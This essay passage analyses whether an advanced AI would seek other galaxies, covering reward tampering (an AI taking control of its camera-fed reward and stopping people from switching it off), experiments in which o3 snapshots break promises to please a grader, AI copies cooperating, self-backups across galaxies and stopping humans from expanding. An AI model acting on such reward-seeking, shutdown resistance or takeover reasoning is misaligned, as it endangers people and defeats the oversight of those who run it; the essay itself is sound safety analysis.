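Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* that an advanced agent could arrive at this goal by reasoning correctly from its evidence. Cohen explains the argument in *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, an interview on the podcast Hear This Idea. In his example, a magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 for how good the world is. A camera films the number, and the AI receives the number it records as its reward. We hope the AI will try to improve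 the world.

Everything the AI has experienced is equally consistent with its reward being the number on the box or the number in front of the camera. To find out which, the AI could put a piece of paper with a different number between the box and the camera. Its reward would then match the number on the paper. From then on, the best plan for getting reward would be to control what the camera sees and make sure that nobody ever interferes.

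The argument needs six assumptions:

1. The AI is at least as good as people at coming up with explanations of where its reward comes from.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty and understands the value of finding things out.
3. It has no strong built-in bias against the explanation that involves the camera.
4. The test is cheap.
5. An AI with a wide enough range of actions could probably find some way to take over the world.
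6. A sufficiently advanced AI will probably beat a weaker opponent in any contest that it is possible to win.

These assumptions don't hold for every AI. For a program that has only ever seen chessboards, "I get reward for winning" is a far simpler explanation than a theory about a computer on a planet, so it would play chess. An AI that maximizes only its next five rewards can't easily give one up to run a test. Cohen says he has designed a cautious agent that the argument doesn't apply to, but he expects ordinary progress to produce agents it does apply to.

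The interviewers asked why the AI wouldn't simply edit its own memory to show the maximum reward, which sounds much easier than world domination. Cohen answered that people would notice and switch it off, so to keep the reward coming it would also have to stop them and guard against comets. He expects such an AI to use all the energy it can get on protecting its reward, including the energy people need to grow food, because nothing in its goal makes it reluctant to use energy. It would build more defences even if they only raised its chance of maximum reward over the next million years from 1 − 10⁻⁶ to 1 − 10⁻⁷.

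Cohen's argument makes a strong case for danger on Earth, but it gives much less reason to expect an AI to expand to other galaxies. In his example, the improvement is worth 9 × 10⁻⁷ of the maximum, and everything the AI does afterwards can add at most another 10⁻⁷. Andromeda is also too far away to be useful within the million-year horizon. Cohen also says that once the AI is almost certain of its reward, untried actions become less attractive because something might go wrong. He was discussing an AI taking apart its own computer, but sending self-copying probes to other galaxies is equally untried.

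AIs with a limited need for security can also cooperate easily. Cohen expects two equally capable AIs of this kind to work together, since one comet defence can protect both of their reward signals. Two AIs that each want to make as many paperclips as possible would not have this reason to share a galaxy.

### Would an AI want its reward?

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Alex Turner disputes the assumption that an AI trained with reward will come to want reward. He argues that reward strengthens the thoughts and habits that came just before it. An AI that gets reward for putting rubbish in a bin was probably thinking about rubbish at the time, so it comes to care about rubbish. Later it may learn that pressing a button would give it reward directly. But it wouldn't press the button, because it would see that doing so would make it care about buttons and leave the rubbish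 on the floor. Turner adds that selecting agents for a trait doesn't guarantee that they will want it. For example, evolution selected people for having descendants, but few people make that their only aim.

Cohen replies that an agent that ignores reward can't do some tasks well. If we keep putting an AI into unfamiliar video games, it has to treat the score as evidence of what it should do. An AI that does this well in every new game is already trying to find out what produces the score and to produce more of it.

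The two arguments are partly about different systems. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne analyse an idealised agent that learns how the world works and plans ahead. Turner later specified that his essay is about methods that train behaviour directly, without such a world model, although he expected the main lessons to carry over. He also accepts that intelligent agents will probably value reward to some extent, as a weaker goal among others. If he is right, an AI's demand for galaxies depends on those other goals. An AI that wants to put as much rubbish as possible into bins has an ordinary count goal, and might seek resources to make more rubbish.

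Recent experiments suggest that training can make a model more inclined to seek reward. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied snapshots of OpenAI's o3 model from a training run without safety training. They trained copies of each snapshot on invented documents. Some copies learned that the system grading their work rewarded finishing the task by any means, and others that it rewarded honesty. Each copy then got a coding task it could finish only by breaking a promise. A late snapshot broke the promise 87% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier snapshot, the figures were 40% and 24%.

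Højmark and colleagues point out that the method can't show whether a model wants the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else. The difference matters a great deal for whether the model would want the resources of other galaxies. A model that wants approval for its own sake has an indexical goal. If it seeks approval so that developers won't modify it, it is protecting some other goal, which could be of any kind discussed so far.

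### How long is "my" reward?

An AI that wants its reward may care only about a very short time. Training usually consists of *episodes*, each ending with a score. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (2019) analyses an agent that maximises its reward within an episode of m steps, where the total cannot exceed m. If an episode lasts an hour, the AI can't use anything more than half a light-hour away to raise its score, which rules out even Jupiter.

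Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes several possible versions of the goal. An AI might want a high score for its current action or for the whole episode, or it might want developers to choose it for real work, whatever its score. A takeover is unlikely if the episode is short, because the AI would have to finish taking over before it is scored. The danger grows if the AI thinks of its entire working life as one long episode.

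The end of an episode may not limit what an AI cares about either. Redwood Research suggests that an AI might expect some future AI to take control and, long afterwards, reward those who helped it. If the AI counts a reward given in a million years as its own, it could care what happens to the whole Milky Way even if its task lasts only an hour.

### Who counts as "me"?

Indexical goals, such as one's own survival, are clearest for humans, who have one body each. Bostrom notes that software can change bodies, copy itself exactly, and swap memories and skills. He suggests that it may be better to tell such agents apart by their final goals than by their bodies or memories. For an AI, survival could therefore mean that the computer it runs on must keep running, that some copy of it must exist, or that something with its goals must exist.

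If any copy will do, other galaxies become useful as places for backups. Suppose each galaxy has a 10% chance of a disaster that destroys everything in it, and the disasters are independent. With a copy in each of n galaxies, the chance that at least one survives is

1 − 0.1ⁿ.

The second galaxy adds 0.09 to this chance, the third adds 0.009 and the tenth adds less than a billionth. The chance again follows the asymptotic curve 1 − e^(−αR), with α at about 2.3 per galaxy. Backups don't have to send anything home, so the AI can use galaxies too far away to help the Earth. But each copy needs only a computer and some power, so it would leave nearly all of its galaxy untouched. Backups don't protect against a danger that all the copies share, such as a flaw in their code.

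For an AI that wants reward, the value of copies depends on how it combines their rewards:

| What the AI wants | Value of another galaxy full of its copies |
|---|---|
| The highest reward for this computer alone | None, except as a means |
| The highest reward for at least one copy | Insurance, which soon becomes negligible |
| The highest average reward across copies | None, if every copy already gets the maximum |
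| The largest total reward across copies | The same for every galaxy |

In the last row, the indexical goal has become a count goal. If each star can run ten billion copies of the AI, and each copy receives a reward of 1 every second, an average galaxy adds 5 × 10²¹ units of reward per second. Like the paperclip maker, the AI would want the last galaxy as much as the first, although it still cares only about itself.

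A smaller version of the same question comes up in training. Redwood Research calls two actions "terminal allies" if they work towards the same thing unconditionally. All the actions in an episode are allies for an AI that wants a high score on the episode, but no two are for an AI that wants a high score only on its current action. When training gives a single score at the end, both AIs behave identically, so training can't reveal which one it has produced. It provides even less evidence about copies in other galaxies, which no training episode has included. Redwood Research doubts that ideas like "reward" apply clearly enough to such situations to remain central to a powerful AI's thinking, and asks how an AI would think about having full control of its reward, or of the stars. It also suspects that if an AI that wants immediate reward has even a slight long-term goal, that goal may come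 to dominate as the AI reflects, because wanting reward now gives it little reason to preserve that desire in its future self.

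## When distance, delay, cost and risk outweigh the gain

An AI that would gain from one more galaxy must still spend resources to reach it, wait for the probe to arrive and accept the risks. Let V be the value of the galaxy when the probe arrives, and c the value of the resources used to send the probe. If there were no delay or risk, the AI should launch whenever V is larger than c.

### The price of a probe

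Bostrom thought V would nearly always be larger. He argued that an AI with mature technology would need to build and launch only one successful self-copying probe to settle much of the observable universe.

Armstrong and Sandberg's plan sends separate probes to every galaxy, so the energy needed for each galaxy is easy to estimate. Sending fusion probes to one galaxy takes about as much energy as the Sun emits in 28 millionths of a second. If that galaxy has 5 × 10¹¹ stars that are on average a tenth as bright as the Sun, they emit 10³² times that much energy in about 1.8 billion years. With the 500-tonne replicators, the energy needed rises to about eight minutes of the Sun's output, and the stars emit about 6 × 10²⁴ times that much over the same period.

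Bostrom made an exception for AIs that arrive after their competitors. Critics think such competitors could matter far more than he allowed, because the universe is so old and large that we are very unlikely to be the first to reach space. Armstrong and Sandberg's results count against this. Probes launched two billion years ago at 80% of light speed could have reached us by now from any of almost ten million galaxies, but we see no sign of a civilisation that sent them. Such civilisations may be very rare, though Armstrong and Sandberg add that settlers could hide fairly easily if they wanted to.

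### Bostrom's note on discounting

An AI might also care less about a paperclip the later it is made. Economists call this *discounting*. At a constant discount rate r, a clip made t years from now counts e^(−rt) times as much as a clip made today. At 1% a year, a clip made in a century counts 37% as much.

The forum post *Rationalists don’t care about the future* argues that an agent like this has no reason to leave its planet. Even at light speed, the number of stars it can reach grows only with the square or cube of time, and an exponential discount always outpaces that growth. The post uses a rate that halves value each decade and concludes that the first ten years contain about 97% of all value. This reverses the shares, since the post's own formula gives 3.3% for the first ten years and 96.7% for the years after them. However, about 99% of the value comes within 120 years, so the post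 is right that the distant future adds almost nothing.

Bostrom answers the objection in a note. The present value of a galaxy that the AI will reach in the distant future is tiny, but so is the present cost of the probe that will get it there. If the AI launches a probe at time t and the flight takes T years, the net value today is

e^(−rt) × (V × e^(−rT) − c).

The first factor makes the result smaller but never changes its sign, so a launch that is worthwhile today will still be worthwhile in 100 million years, even though the galaxy is a negligible share of the AI's total.

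Bostrom adds that gains and costs shrink alike "modulo a constant factor". That factor is e^(−rT), the share of the value that remains after discounting at annual rate r over a flight of T years, and it is constant only if every flight takes equally long. At a rate of 1% a year, a trip of 5 light years at nearly light speed leaves 95% of the value. A trip to Andromeda, 2.5 million light years away, leaves e^(−25,000), a decimal with more than 10,000 zeros before its first nonzero digit.

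### An AI that never leaves its galaxy

Bostrom gives no figures for how patient an AI would have to be, so the calculation here is a new one. It assumes that the AI's goal is linear, that its discount rate is constant, that the probe flies at almost the speed of light, and that nothing goes wrong. It also assumes that Andromeda is worth 10³² times the cost of the probe, all of it gained on arrival. The crossing then pays if

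10³² × e^(−2,500,000r) > 1,

which means r < ln(10³²) / 2,500,000, or about 0.003% a year. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Highest discount rate at which the crossing pays |
|---|---|
| As above | 0.0029% a year |
| Andromeda is worth 10²⁴ probes | 0.0022% |
| Andromeda is worth 10⁴⁰ probes | 0.0037% |
| The value arrives only as fast as the stars shine | 0.0025% |
| The probe flies at 80% of light speed | 0.0024% |
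| The probe flies at 10% of light speed | 0.0003% |
| The AI has to bring the resources home, at light speed | 0.0015% |

The limit depends on the logarithm of the galaxy's value, so making Andromeda a hundred million times more valuable raises the limit by only a quarter. The length of the flight has a much larger effect, because doubling it halves the limit.

Travelling 5 light-years to a new star would be worthwhile even at a discount rate of 50% a year, including a few decades to build solar collectors there. A linear AI with a discount rate between 0.003% and 50% would therefore fill its own galaxy, star by star, and stop at the edge. Even 0.01% a year is too high for travel to Andromeda to be worthwhile. Bostrom mentions elsewhere that a very high discount rate could stop an AI from developing some technologies.

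Stops along the way would help a little. If there were a lone star every 500,000 light years, each stage would be worthwhile at rates up to about 0.009% a year. Beyond Andromeda, the distances are much greater. *Space races*, a study of how to settle the universe quickly, points out that most of the matter in a sphere lies far from its centre, at an average of three-quarters of the radius. For the reachable universe, that average is more than 12 billion light years, so a direct flight to a typical galaxy is worthwhile only at rates below about 0.0000006% a year. An AI could instead go from one galaxy to the next, but the expansion of space would keep widening the gaps between groups of galaxies.

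### Where the discount rate comes from

These limits apply to an AI that cares less about later paperclips, which is hard to establish from its behaviour. The AI in Forethought's wage example discounts future payments, but one reader of the forum post explained why this is weak evidence that it cares less about the future. Someone saving for a purchase in the distant future also prefers money now, because they can invest it, and they make the same trades as someone who doesn't care about the distant future at all.

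An AI might also discount the future because it may not survive to see it. Growiec and Prettner (2025) find that the risk of human extinction has to be part of people's discount rate, whereas people can partly or fully hedge against their own deaths by having children. Probes are a similar hedge for an AI. A 1% chance each year that something destroys the AI's computers on Earth would be a reason to launch probes soon, because it wouldn't endanger those that had already left.

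Dangers to the probe lower the value of the crossing, but uncertainty about them limits the reduction. Suppose the AI is 99% sure that a probe faces a 1% risk of destruction every year, and thinks there is a 1% chance that the risk is negligible. The probe then has about a 1% chance of arriving, compared with e^(−25,000) if the AI were certain of the 1% annual risk, and the crossing is still worth 10³⁰ probes. Danger is therefore much less likely than impatience to stop a linear AI from sending probes.

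Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, expect mature civilisations to be patient because they will have removed most threats to their existence. They also suggest that impatient civilisations never start long projects, so the ones that act on the largest scale will be patient. These arguments may help predict which aliens we could meet, but not how patient an AI from Earth would be.

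The result also depends on which clock the AI uses to discount future value. *Redshifted civilizations, galactic empires, and the Fermi paradox* (2025) discusses how time passes more slowly for fast travellers. At 99% of light speed, the flight to Andromeda takes about 356,000 years by the probe's own clock, and an AI that discounted by that clock could still find the trip worthwhile at a rate of 0.02% per year. Sandberg and colleagues suggest that a civilisation could hibernate until the reward arrives. If it discounts only the time it experiences, it loses nothing by waiting, provided it has nothing better to do in the meantime. For an AI that thinks a million times faster than a person and discounts at 1% per year of experience, a five-year flight to the nearest stars keeps only e^(−50,000) of the value, so it wouldn't leave the solar system unless it slowed itself down.

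Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, explain that designers discount an agent's rewards partly to keep the total finite, and that some common methods lead the agent to change its plans over time. Hyperbolic discounting, a well-known alternative to exponential discounting, divides the value of a reward t years away by, for example, 1 + 0.01t. An AI that used this formula would also discount the first year by about 1%, but Andromeda would keep 1/25,001 of its value and be worth about 4 × 10²⁷ probes. The AI would launch at once, because each year of delay would lose value equal to about 10²¹ probes.

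Even a patient AI might delay its launch to wait for a better engine. *Relativistic Generalization of the Incentive Trap of Interstellar Travel* (2017) describes the risk that a faster probe, launched later, overtakes the first one. A probe at 80% of light speed takes about 600,000 years longer to reach Andromeda than one at 99%, so the AI could wait almost that long for the faster design and still arrive sooner. No later design could save more than about 25,000 years over the probe at 99%, so the prospect of a faster probe can't justify delaying expansion forever.

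### Colonies that change their goals

A colony in another galaxy can't get instructions quickly, so the AI has to trust it. If the colony's goal changes along the way, the AI has spent resources creating a rival. Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, argues that selection may eventually determine how colonists at the frontier behave, whatever their founders wanted, because the colonies that spread fastest leave the most descendants.

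The risk that a probe's goal will change depends on how many times the probes copy themselves. The far edge of the Milky Way is about 75,000 light years away, which is 15,000 generations if the probes copy themselves every 5 light years. If each generation has a one in 10,000 chance of changing its goal, only about 22% of the lineages that get there still have the original goal. Armstrong and Sandberg reply to Hanson that an AI could fire probes straight at their targets, with at most two steps between the founder and any colony. With two steps and the same error rate, 99.98% would keep the original goal. An impatient AI can't rely on such long flights, so its probes would face a higher risk of goal changes.

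People have similar fears about human settlements. Nautilus' *Why We Should Think Twice About Colonizing Space* asks whether colonisation would lead to a dystopia instead of the utopia its supporters hope for.

Expansion could also provoke existing rivals, but staying at home is also risky. Armstrong and Sandberg imagine civilisations that would all be happy to leave the universe empty, but each fears that another will take the galaxies and use them as a base for attack. Each knows that the others will see its defensive measures as aggression. They argue that every civilisation has a reason to claim the galaxies first, since doing so requires so few resources.

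### The same risk for different goals

Suppose that each launch to a new galaxy has an independent one-in-a-million chance of creating a rival that takes everything the AI has, except that the logarithmic AI again keeps one star. The AI should stop when the expected loss from another launch exceeds the expected gain. The table compares this with a risk taken once, for the whole project, by an AI that has one galaxy and could win all 20 billion.

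| Goal (R in galaxies for the last two) | Stops at about, if every launch is risky | Largest single risk it would take for all the galaxies |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1 million galaxies | 99.999999995% |
| Logarithmic | 27,000 galaxies | 47% |
| R/(1 + R) | 1,000 galaxies | 50% |
| 1 − e^(−R) | 14 galaxies | 37% |

If every launch is risky, even the paperclip maker stops once it has a million galaxies, because another launch would put them at risk. It leaves 99.995% of the reachable galaxies unclaimed. If there is only a single risk, the linear AI will accept it at almost any level, and the other three will accept it even when the chance of loss is more than a third.

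A design flaw shared by all the probes is closer to a single risk, while colonies whose goals drift independently are closer to many separate risks. But few colonies could threaten everything the AI has. Seven-eighths of the reachable galaxies can never affect the Earth, so a rebellion in one of them could destroy only what lies nearer to it. For an AI patient enough to want them, the far galaxies are therefore safer to settle than the near ones.

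### Goals that count expansion as a cost

Bostrom also defends the *orthogonality thesis*, which holds that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any goal. Critics have used this thesis against his claim about expansion. If an AI can have almost any goal, its goal could be to leave nature unspoiled, to keep its activities within the solar system, or to use as few resources as possible. Developers might choose such goals deliberately. An AI with one of these goals could assign negative value to acquiring another galaxy, even if reaching it required no resources.

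This is a sound objection to the idea that every goal leads to expansion, but Bostrom claims only that an extremely wide range of goals does. He also mentions AIs whose values require them to abstain from some technology.

Researchers have tried to build a related kind of restraint into AI systems by penalising side effects. In its simplest form, the AI maximises

task score − λ × (change from a baseline),

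where λ (lambda) sets the strength of the penalty. As *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) explains, the baseline is often what would have happened if the AI had done nothing. If each galaxy adds the same amount to the score and the same amount to the penalty, the AI wants either all of them or none, depending on λ. If the penalty has an upper limit, a linear AI might pay the maximum once and then settle every further galaxy without any extra penalty.

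How change is measured also matters. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes two measures. *Relative reachability* penalises the AI for losing the ability to reach other states of the world, which encourages reversible actions. *Attainable utility preservation* penalises it for substantially changing its ability to pursue a set of other goals. Relative reachability might allow an AI to take control of a galaxy without altering it, because doing so closes off few options. Attainable utility preservation would penalise this heavily, because a galaxy's resources would help with nearly any goal.

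A strong penalty can stop the AI from doing anything. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) points out that this gets worse as AIs get better at predicting the consequences of their actions. In a chaotic world, even a small action changes many details, and a very capable AI would foresee more of them. If designers weaken the penalty so that the AI can work, it may no longer prevent serious harm. A strong penalty might keep a superintelligent AI from expanding into space, but it might also make the AI useless.

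### Leaving home to stop others

An AI that dislikes expansion might still send probes to every galaxy to prevent anyone else from settling there. Armstrong and Sandberg call these "police probes". The probes would have to arrive first, because space is expanding and nobody could catch a fugitive that had a long enough head start and travelled at close to light speed. They could then wait unobtrusively and leave nearly everything untouched.

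Whether an AI would send probes to protect galaxies from settlers depends on whether it wants nobody to spoil them or only wants not to spoil them itself. Suppose a police probe spoils one of a galaxy's 5 × 10¹¹ star systems. An AI that wants everyone to leave nature alone should send the probe if there is more than a two in a trillion chance that it will save the galaxy from settlers. The AI could hardly be sure enough that it is alone to justify not sending the probe. An AI that cares only about its own conduct has no such reason to send one, though its goal would also have to cover any machines it builds.

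Side-effect penalties can have the same flaw. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) reports an experiment in which an agent has to walk to a goal in a simulated sushi restaurant with a conveyor belt. With no penalty, the agent reaches the goal without touching anything. With a penalty for irreversible changes from the starting state, it takes a dish off the belt to prevent a change that would have happened even if the agent had not been there. It leaves the dish alone if the penalty instead measures changes from what would have happened had the agent done nothing. An AI with the first kind of penalty would have a reason to stop aliens from settling their own galaxies and to stop stars from burning out.

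Thrift can lead to expansion in a similar way. An AI that only wants to limit its own use of resources stays at home, but one that wants to conserve the universe's resources would see the energy radiated by every star as waste. Sandberg and colleagues predict that a civilisation saving energy for the distant future would suppress natural processes that use it up.

An AI that wants nobody to expand into space also has a reason to stop humans, the only potential settlers it knows to exist. It could do so without sending probes to other galaxies.
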